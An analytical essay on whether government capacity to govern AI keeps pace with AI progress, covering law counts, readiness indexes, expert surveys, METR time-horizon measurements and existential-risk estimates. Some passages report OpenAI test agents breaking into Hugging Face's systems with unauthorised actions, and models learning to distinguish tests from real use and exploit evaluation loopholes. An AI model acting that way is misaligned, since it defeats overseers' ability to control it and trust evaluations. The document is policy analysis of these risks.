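A count of bills leaves out rules that regulators issue without a new act of the legislature. China has only one law in the country ranking, but Stanford HAI's own timeline for 2025 includes the mandatory labelling rules for AI-generated content that Chinese regulators issued in March of that year. The ranking also has no row for the European Union, whose AI Act places duties on companies in all its member states.

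A count also treats every law as a step in the same direction. Montana's 2025 Right to Compute Act limits government restrictions on people's use of computing, though it also requires risk management where AI controls critical infrastructure. Japan's 2025 law mainly promotes AI research and use. The tallies include Colorado's act, although its duties had not yet taken effect. Texas legislators cut most private-sector obligations from their bill before passing it, but the law counts as much as the original bill would have.

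The number of AI laws counted also depends on how they are found. Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), which charts the G20 figures, explains that the compilers search legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", then check the results with AI-based analysis and by hand. A statute that never mentions AI, such as one on fraud or product safety, is unlikely to appear, however often courts apply it to AI. Each law counts once, even if it contains a dozen AI provisions. Because the count is cumulative, it does not fall when a government repeals a law.

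A rising count of regulations can be misleading, as the US federal record shows. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) reported that federal agencies introduced 59 AI-related regulations in 2024, up from 25 in 2023. In January 2025 a new administration rescinded earlier AI directives and began removing rules it saw as barriers, so within a month the 2024 trend no longer matched the direction of policy.

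Stanford HAI states most of these limits itself. It warns that the number of laws does not measure their significance, that lists of national AI strategies show intent rather than progress, and that its method has changed since the previous edition. State legislatures passed 131 AI laws in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* page, so the 150 passed in 2025 were a rise of about 15 per cent. There is no reason why the number of laws should double whenever a model's abilities do, and a legislature that tried to make it do so would govern worse. Anyone who compares the 15 per cent rise with a capability that doubles every few months has therefore not shown that AI is outrunning the law.

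More attention to AI doesn't necessarily mean that governance is keeping up, either. Five witnesses spoke at AI-related hearings of the US Congress in 2017, and 102 did in 2025. More hearings probably help legislators notice problems. But industry's share of the witnesses rose from 13 to 37 per cent between the Congress that began in 2017 and the one that began in 2025, so part of the increase is expertise that Congress gets from the industry.

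### What the indexes measure

Government readiness indexes measure more than the ability to govern AI. The best known comes from Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, which scored 195 governments in 2025 on 69 indicators. Credit Libanais, a Lebanese bank that summarised the results, says the index is meant to measure how far a government can use AI to benefit the public. One of its six pillars covers governance, defined by whether a government has clear principles for shaping how AI develops. Another covers computing infrastructure. A government could therefore raise its ranking by building data centres and introducing chatbots in its tax office, which would add to what it has to govern without improving its ability to do so.

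The rankings are also a poor measure of change over time. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) reported that the Philippines had risen to 49th place with 57.76 points out of 100. But a rank only compares countries with each other, so if every government fell behind AI at the same rate, every rank would stay the same.

China came sixth in that index with 75.55 points, having passed one AI law by Stanford HAI's count. China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026) describes a Chinese-made index of AI governance that placed China second, behind the United States. These results don't contradict each other, because the indexes measure different things, but a government can choose the one in which it does best. Another index, the *AGILE Index 2025* (2025), assesses 40 countries on 43 indicators. Its first edition covered 14 countries, and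 the compilers have since revised the method, so a change in a country's score between editions may come from the revision.

The Global Index on Responsible AI is better evidence because it separates what governments promise from what they can do. The Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa published the second edition, which covers 135 countries, in July 2026. According to the EU-Africa Chamber of Commerce's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, the main finding is that laws, strategies and international commitments are spreading faster than the institutions, enforcement tools and transparency mechanisms that would protect people's rights. The weakest area is governments' own use of AI in public services. Governments often fail to disclose or monitor these systems even as they move to regulate private ones, according to a release carried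 by African Wireless Communications (2026).

This is evidence for part of the capacity claim, because it places the shortfall in applying and enforcing decisions that have already been made. It does not support the headline it was reported under. Governments produce both commitments and institutions, and one can lag behind the other whether AI is advancing quickly or not at all. The index is also about human rights, so a country could score well on it and still be unable to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

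Stanford HAI makes the same leap in its summary of the 2026 report, describing a "widening gap between what AI can do and how prepared we are", as quoted in Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The report has many measurements of what AI can do, but for preparedness it has counts of laws, strategies, hearings and spending. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report*, the co-chairs, Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault, write that the field is "scaling faster than the systems around it can adapt", directly after saying that the data "does not point in a single direction". Their judgement is informed by a great deal of data and may well be correct, but it can't be calculated from the report's figures.

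### What experts expect

Where measurement fails, researchers can ask experts. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, did this for Europe with a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey of the range of expert opinion and the reasons for disagreement, whereas an ordinary Delphi aims for consensus. In April 2024 they invited 203 people from universities, think tanks, industry and EU institutions. Twenty-nine took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second, which ended in June. Twelve answered both. The first round had eight academics, seven people from think tanks and non-governmental organisations, five EU policymakers and two people from industry.

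Panellists rated how likely it was that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Eighty-one per cent called this likely or very likely, and the rest were neutral. Most also thought it undesirable.

The same panel also chose the three most important gaps in the EU's approach to AI regulation from a list of ten. Only 23 per cent chose the pace of technology, while 55 per cent chose the concentration of power in the largest American AI companies. The lack of citizen participation, the lack of global governance bodies and too little investment in public digital infrastructure were each chosen by 45 per cent. So most of the panel believed that governments would fall behind, but most also thought other problems were more pressing. Perhaps they thought no EU policy would remove the lag. One panellist called the idea that regulation necessarily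 lags innovation "an old argument and not universally true".

In the second round, panellists rated six options for keeping EU rules on AI up to date. Enough resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities came first, with 80 points out of a possible 90, and two-thirds of those who answered rated this "very important". Updating the law through delegated and implementing acts followed with 71. A technology-neutral definition of AI, which EU officials have favoured to future-proof the law, scored 65, and regulatory sandboxes came last with 61. Eighty per cent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation. One panellist cited Britain, saying developers had promised early access for testing there but had not provided it.

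The panel was also pessimistic about the outcome it most wanted, robust global governance by the end of the decade. Eighty-six per cent thought this desirable, but only 28 per cent thought it likely.

These percentages describe very few people. The 81 per cent in the first round is 18 of the 22 panellists, and 23 per cent is five. Even if the 22 had been a random sample of European experts, the true share expecting governments to fall behind could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 93 per cent. The sample was not random, because six in seven of those invited never answered, and people who worry about AI governance may be more likely to fill in a questionnaire about it. Ojanen and colleagues acknowledge that the shortage of industry respondents may have produced more faith in formal regulation, and that panellists found the ranking questions hard to answer. The second round did not ask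 panellists to reconsider their first-round answers, so the 81 per cent is closer to the result of a single poll than to a view they still held after discussion.

Even a large and representative panel could not settle whether governance is keeping up. The question did not define "keep up", so in 2034 an optimist and a pessimist could both claim that the state of Europe had proved them right. Experts also see the same headlines, law counts and indexes as everyone else, which may partly explain their agreement. They are more useful on matters they see at first hand. Five of the panellists in each round worked in the European Commission or Parliament, and others studied enforcement professionally. When such people rank staff and resources as more important than the drafting of the law, there is good reason to examine staffing and resources closely.

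## How fast are AI and the digital economy moving?

Most of the European panel expected AI to develop too fast for governments, but they were not asked about a specific kind of speed. The abilities of the best systems, their use by people and firms, company investment and the wider digital economy all change at different rates. An official who inspects new models has to keep up with their abilities, while a labour ministry can mostly watch how many people and firms use AI.

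### How METR measures capability

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it because it is hard to tell from benchmark scores what a system can do in practice.

METR gives skilled people and AI agents the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeed, so completions of one hour and four hours count as two hours. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve, which can be written as

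P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h divided by 4^(1/β), so with β = 1 it is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take human testers, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The testers have about five years' experience on average but have never seen the project before, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to new hires or freelancers. A two-hour horizon therefore does not mean that an agent can replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

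The 50 per cent success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks varies widely. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, an agent running GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Five independent attempts, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, would give an attacker a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, but retrying would not help on tasks the agent always fails.

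| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Released February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Released November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The first four values come from a table METR (2026) published in January, using a larger set of tasks than before. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. On the older tasks, GPT-5's horizon was about 137 minutes, so the choice of tasks alone changed the result by more than half.

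### Seven months or 89 days?

The original paper found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 89 days if the trend starts in 2024, or 109 days on the older tasks. Doubling every seven months means roughly threefold growth in a year, while doubling every 89 days means 17-fold growth, so a government's plans for next year would depend heavily on which figure it used.

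In METR's data, the horizon grew about 200-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.6 months. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, but if GPT-4's value is right, the low end gives a doubling time of 5.4 months and the high end 3.5 months. The data therefore give a much more precise estimate of how fast the horizon has grown than of how long it is now.

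The growth surprised people who follow it closely. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance that it would be under 15 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours by early March, which made the forecast look much too conservative.

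A statistical objection applies to the faster figures. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling in the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about two to 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

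Some of the growth since GPT-4 took place in that easy stretch, and a trend line that starts in 2024 probably includes part of it. But that does not explain the later growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was already past 30 minutes in February 2025, and a year later Opus 4.6's was about 12 times as long, a doubling every three to four months. So the recent speed-up on these tasks looks real to me, even if 89 days is too precise a figure for the doubling time.

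### When the tasks became too short

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A model's horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so METR needs tasks that the model fails fairly often, and it had few that were long enough. For many of the longest, it also had only an estimate of how long a person would take. Measuring this is expensive, because timing a 100-hour task means paying an expert for several weeks, and a reliable result requires more than one expert.

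On 20 November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update included much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgement. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

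Two weeks earlier, METR had reported on the speed of progress inside Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks with access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, again with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff said the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster, because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

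Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Such access also depends on company policy, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out* (2026) points out. A government that relied on the estimate would be trusting METR's judgement of evidence that Anthropic chose to show METR.

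### Seven weeks at the top

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fits all models and benchmarks together, so a model's score can shift slightly when new data on other models are added. Developers can tune a model for particular benchmarks, which Epoch tries to offset by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards.

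According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The technologist Ramez Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*: among the models METR has measured, about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the doubling time fell from about seven and a half months to about four. These figures are close to METR's older and newer trends, but they do not independently confirm them, because the conversion is based on METR's own data.

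Since September 2024 the best score has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year in Epoch AI's later data. The doubling that METR found inside Anthropic does not yet stand out in that data. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. METR's data also included models that Anthropic had not released, which may be another reason.

GPT-4 led the index for about a year. Since February 2024 the lead has changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure one model's time horizon, even with its tasks and software already in place. In May it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. If a regulator's full review took three months, the lead would typically change once or twice before the review ended.

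That is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that loses the lead usually stays in use, so a late review can still protect its users. The new leader may also be barely better than the old one. In the autumn, GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Epoch's uncertainty ranges often span several points, so some changes of leader may not reflect a real difference in ability.

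A regulator that starts from scratch with each model will always be behind. It would do better to test models before release, focus on what each one can do that its predecessor could not, and inspect how the developer does its own testing. Speed also matters because open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of only four months on Epoch AI's index since January 2026. A dangerous ability found in a closed model may be available for anyone to download a few months later, although an average score cannot show when a particular ability will spread.

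### How much of this carries over to real work?

Naam argues that the benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in practice. In internal company data, agents reached 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, a figure he had adjusted upwards to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons estimated from the ECI were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolating METR's chart would predict.

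OpenAI's figures for longer tasks look different. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimates that its agents' success rate rose between March and October 2026 from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, which suggests that the task length they could manage at a given low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if agents improved at long tasks faster than they became reliable at short ones.

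The success rate that matters depends on the use. A hospital or a bank needs a system that almost never fails, so Naam's figures are the better guide to how soon it can hand work over to AI. A criminal looking for one weakness in a network can tolerate many failures, so the horizon at a 50% success rate, or an even lower rate, is more informative.

Epoch's staff also tried six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on real tasks from their work. None met the standard the staff expect of an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

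### Users, investment and trade

Individuals took up AI much faster than firms did. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 800 million in October 2025. Over nearly the same period, the share of American firms that told the US Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7 to 9.7 per cent. The Bureau later widened its question to cover any business function, which raised the reported share, so newer figures are not comparable with these. The user and firm figures also measure different things. OpenAI counts anyone who asks ChatGPT one question a week as a user, and a firm may answer no to the Bureau if its employees use ChatGPT without telling their managers.

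AI companies use their own products far more heavily. The median OpenAI researcher used coding agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026, 62 per cent more than in September.

Investment is growing quickly too. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend more than $600 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly data centres and their chips, which was over 50% more than in 2025. Some of this spending appears in trade statistics. The World Trade Organization (WTO) found that AI-related goods, such as chips and servers, accounted for nearly half of the growth in goods trade in the first half of 2025 but less than a sixth of that trade, so they must have grown about five times as fast as all other goods.

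The wider digital economy is growing much more slowly. In 2025 exports of digitally deliverable services rose by 9 per cent in developed economies, to almost $4.2 trillion, and by 10 per cent in developing ones, to about $1.3 trillion, according to *International trade* (2026) from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. These are services that a supplier could send over a network, such as insurance or accounting, whether or not it did. The WTO, which tries to count only services actually delivered that way, forecast growth of 6.1 per cent for 2025. Total world trade grew by about 7.5 per cent and services trade by about 8 per cent, according to *Global Trade Update (April 2026)* (2026).

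| What is growing | Period | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Longest measured time horizon | March 2023 to February 2026 | 4.6 months |
| Weekly ChatGPT users | November 2023 to October 2025 | 8 months |
| Share of US firms using AI, by the Census Bureau's older question | September 2023 to August 2025 | 17 months |
| Exports of digitally deliverable services | At the 2025 rate | 7 to 8 years |

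People who speak of "digital and AI acceleration" treat the trends at the top and bottom of this table as one process. Digital trade is large and governments may well regulate it badly, but it takes seven years to double, which is enough time to write a treaty. Trade figures miss some of the change, however, because free use of a foreign chatbot adds nothing to exports.

### Does slow diffusion leave institutions time?

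*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) distinguishes AI capability from adoption by separating the invention of new methods, the development of products, the first use of those products, and diffusion, in which organisations change how they work to benefit from them. Only the early stages can move as fast as benchmark scores improve, while diffusion is slow. Similarly, factories that replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first, and owners took decades to redesign buildings and jobs around electric power.

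"AI as Normal Technology" also counts electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. It argues that AI's effects depend on people putting it to use, and that they do so most slowly where mistakes could cause serious harm. Laws, professional standards and liability already slow adoption in medicine and finance. If this is right, institutions have years to learn from small failures before AI reaches the most sensitive parts of society. The paper recommends policies that build resilience, the ability to limit and recover from harm, rather than drastic measures against a superintelligence that may never arrive.

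The Census figures and the failures on real work support this argument. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised by the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks. For employment, schools or public services, slow diffusion probably gives governments more time than the time horizon suggests.

It gives them much less time to deal with harm that does not depend on adoption. In July 2026 OpenAI agents still under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any customer having to buy or trust them first. Heavy use of AI inside the laboratories also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it could speed up the invention of new systems while the rest of the economy is still adopting old ones.

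They can reasonably reply that weak isolation of a test system is an ordinary security failure, which ordinary measures such as better isolation, monitoring and liability could reduce. OpenAI also says that people remain central to its research. But these measures have to be in place before a developer starts a test, so the years that diffusion takes provide no extra time to introduce them.

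## What does the scale of existential risk add to the argument?

Developers and officials could learn from the break-in at Hugging Face and change how companies isolate their test systems. Much safety regulation has grown out of failures. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, the US Congress required drug makers to prove that new drugs worked. The law came too late for those children, but it protected later patients.

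The scale claim adds that an irreversible disaster leaves nobody able to pass such a law. This holds even without further AI progress, because a small, constant chance of such a disaster adds up over the years.

Suppose the chance of an irreversible disaster is p in each year that certain safeguards are missing. Over a governance lag of L years, the total chance is

1 − (1 − p)^L.

With a five-year lag, the total risk is about 2.5 per cent if the yearly risk, p, is 0.5 per cent, and about 9.6 per cent if p is 2 per cent. Both values of p are assumptions to illustrate the calculation, not estimates of the danger from AI. Cutting the lag to three years lowers the totals to about 1.5 and 5.9 per cent, provided the safeguards then work perfectly. If the safeguards only halve the risk, a government that had them from the first day would still face a total risk of about 4.9 per cent over five years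 at the higher rate.

Speed matters here only if it raises p. If p starts at 0.5 per cent and doubles every year, the five-year total is about 15 per cent, and half of that comes from the fifth year.

A government cannot easily find out which annual rate it faces. Someone who starts out thinking 0.5 and 2 per cent equally likely, and then sees five years without a disaster, should favour the lower rate by only about 52 to 48. The evidence dilemma is therefore worst for irreversible harm, because a period without disaster is such weak evidence that the risk is low.

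### One catastrophe or slow damage

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates three irreversible outcomes: extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors can never recover, and permanent disempowerment. In the last, people may live on in comfort but have lost all meaningful influence over the future and any realistic way to regain it. Evidence that AI could cause a terrible disaster is not yet evidence for any of these. People live in scattered places and varied conditions, so anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain why efforts to intervene, adapt and survive would fail everywhere.

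The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to such outcomes. A *decisive* risk is one of abrupt catastrophe, such as a very capable AI system taking control. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption. These harms weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes them to collapse permanently.

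The capacity to deal with a decisive risk has to exist beforehand. Officials need to test systems before release and be able to stop a dangerous project quickly. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) call for the most demanding version of this capacity, an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development worldwide on demand. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards extinction as a likely result of present methods. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt now should want humanity to be capable of one. Their case for having the capacity is reasonable, but the monitoring it requires would be expensive and intrusive even if nobody ever ordered a halt.

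An off switch is of little use against accumulative risk, because there may be no clear moment to use it. Regulators can learn from each small harm, but someone also has to add up the harms across elections, finance and employment, and notice when recovery is becoming harder. Even perfect AI testing could miss these trends, so governments would need competition and labour policy as well as testing. They would also need to keep staff who can take over tasks from AI systems, so that handing over a decision does not become permanent.

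### What experts estimate

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a median probability of 10 per cent, and a mean of 18.3 per cent, that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

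*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in 2023 the median answer to that question was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. The median has since doubled, while the mean has risen by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10.

The researchers disagree widely. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers were at or below 1 per cent and a quarter were at or above 25 per cent. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading companies. The answers also depend heavily on who is asked. At a public event at Harvard with a self-selected audience, the median answer to a similar question was about 50 per cent.

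A 2026 study led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), produced a more alarming headline. TechTarget reported that experts gave 18 of 24 categories of AI risk more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and called the threshold for a catastrophe "deliberately high". The researchers counted a harm as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisational-scale damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold in 2005. The researchers had first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Their figures are serious estimates of very large harm, but they are almost no guide to the chance of extinction.

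The study was a three-round Delphi survey of 272 specialists from 37 countries. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, looking ahead to 2030. On average they gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm, and weapons and cyberattacks 21 per cent. Both estimates fell to 12 per cent when the specialists assumed that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures.

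Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the 18 risks into a single probability. If each had exactly a 10 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent, but one event could fall into several categories. They also acknowledge that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists in a danger may overrate it.

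The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveys both subject experts and skilled forecasters. In its 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median estimate of 3 per cent for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. "Superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. In late spring 2026, FRI asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg article carried by Insider.gr concluded from FRI's surveys that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

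| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (AI Impacts, 2024) | Extinction or similarly permanent, severe disempowerment | None | Median 10%; middle half of answers from 1% to 25% |
| AI risk specialists (Saeri and colleagues, 2025) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | Over 10% for each of 18 risks |
| AI experts (FRI, 2022) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 3% |
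| Superforecasters (FRI, 2022) | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | Median 0.38% |

The formula needs the yearly chance of disaster while safeguards are missing, which none of these groups estimated. Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the FRI experts' 3 per cent comes to about 0.04 per cent a year, or 0.2 per cent over a five-year lag. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Spread evenly, 10 per cent in a decade is about 1 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over the same lag. The result therefore differs more than 25-fold depending on which expert estimate is used.

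Other insiders have given even higher figures, but they were estimating different things. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has put the risk of extinction at about 50 per cent without giving a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

### The evidence on misuse and loss of control

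The evidence about misuse is more direct than the evidence about extinction. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The tests did not show that the models would give such help, but the possibility was a sensible reason for caution. For cyberattacks, there is evidence of actual use, since AI companies have found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in their operations.

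Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 they judged that existing systems lacked the abilities this would require but were getting better at working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a reassuring test result is now weaker evidence of safety. In the attack on Hugging Face five months later, OpenAI's agents did things their developers had not authorised. People were able to stop them, so the incident does not meet the definition of loss of control, but it shows that agents can take unauthorised actions, which is part of the path towards it.

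In a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers in October 2026, 37.9 per cent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. But more than four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10 per cent chance.

### Estimates without a track record

Nobody can check an estimate of the risk of human extinction against past cases. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, told the BBC that 10 per cent within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that nobody knows how to estimate it (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). When Svenska Dagbladet polled 50 Nordic researchers and experts, three mathematics professors put the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050 at 60 to 80 per cent. Others called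 the risk low, and some said too little is known to give any figure (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

Answers about the future of AI can also depend heavily on wording. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2042 but every occupation to become automatable only by 2098, though these sound like nearly the same event. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the survey by noting that four versions of its extinction question produced similar medians in 2023, three of 5 per cent and one of 10 per cent. That shows the answers are fairly stable, but they could still be wrong. The superforecasters do have a track record, but it comes from questions that resolved within a few years.

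The estimates deserve little trust as numbers, but that is no reason for a government to act as if the risk were zero. The size of the risk matters more when a measure has greater downsides. Suppose a measure removes a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 0.38 per cent, the measure lowers it by about 0.04 percentage points, equivalent to saving about three million of the eight billion people alive. If the risk is 10 per cent, the benefit is about 26 times as large. Testing and incident reporting would be worth paying for at either level of risk if they reduced it by anything close to a tenth. A worldwide halt to AI development would have far greater downsides, including lost medical research, so the case for it depends much more on which estimate is right.

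A low forecast of disaster is also a poor argument against regulation. As a reader of Hanania's article points out, some forecasters may think disaster is unlikely because they expect governments to act. If a government used those forecasts to justify doing nothing, it would remove one of the reasons they were low.

### Distraction and bad rules

Some sceptics say that talk of doomsday distracts from the harm AI does now and could lead to rules that favour the largest companies (TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026)). Some press coverage has been careless. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* cites headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity, although the survey question had also covered severe disempowerment.

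Researchers do not seem to have lost sight of present harms. In the latest AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46 per cent who said so of powerful AI with badly set goals. Governments may focus more narrowly. TechTarget argues that they respond quickly to cybersecurity and national security but put off dealing with fairness, jobs and concentrated power. But its main example is an American executive order on early access to new models, which followed a scare about cyberattacks rather than predictions of extinction. Accumulative risk also weakens the contrast between present and existential harm, because it consists of present harms that nobody repairs.

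The worry about bad rules is stronger. If everything is at stake, almost any measure can look proportionate. Talk of extinction can also serve as a securitising move, an attempt to have AI accepted as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued in 2023 that countries which break limits on computing power should face air strikes on their data centres. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks centralised control of AI is the greatest danger. Even Barnett and Scher, who favour the off switch, rate its risk of locking in harmful values or institutions as medium.

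The argument from irreversibility also applies to permanent authoritarian rule, so it limits what governments may do to prevent an AI disaster. It is a reason to prefer powers that expire, that courts can review and that a later government can give up. Accepting the risk also does not commit anyone to a particular policy. AI Impacts asked survey respondents what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34 per cent chose a faster pace, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent a slower one.

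### Without the extinction estimates

Most of the case for more governance capacity does not depend on the extinction estimates. Suppose the worst AI could do was cause a disaster that killed a million people, after which societies recovered and changed their laws. At the yearly rates assumed earlier, a five-year lag would mean roughly 25,000 to 100,000 expected deaths. That would justify pre-release testing of models, reporting duties, and an authority that can stop a dangerous product. Even without the risk of such a disaster, governments would need capacity to deal with everyday harms such as fraud.

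However, the argument would be much less urgent if every disaster were recoverable. A government could then sensibly let some problems show themselves before it made rules, as it does with most products, and it would have to weigh AI against other dangers that kill many people. There would be only a very weak case for a worldwide halt, but there would still be a case for an authority that could quickly shut down a single dangerous system, since even a recoverable disaster is worth stopping early.

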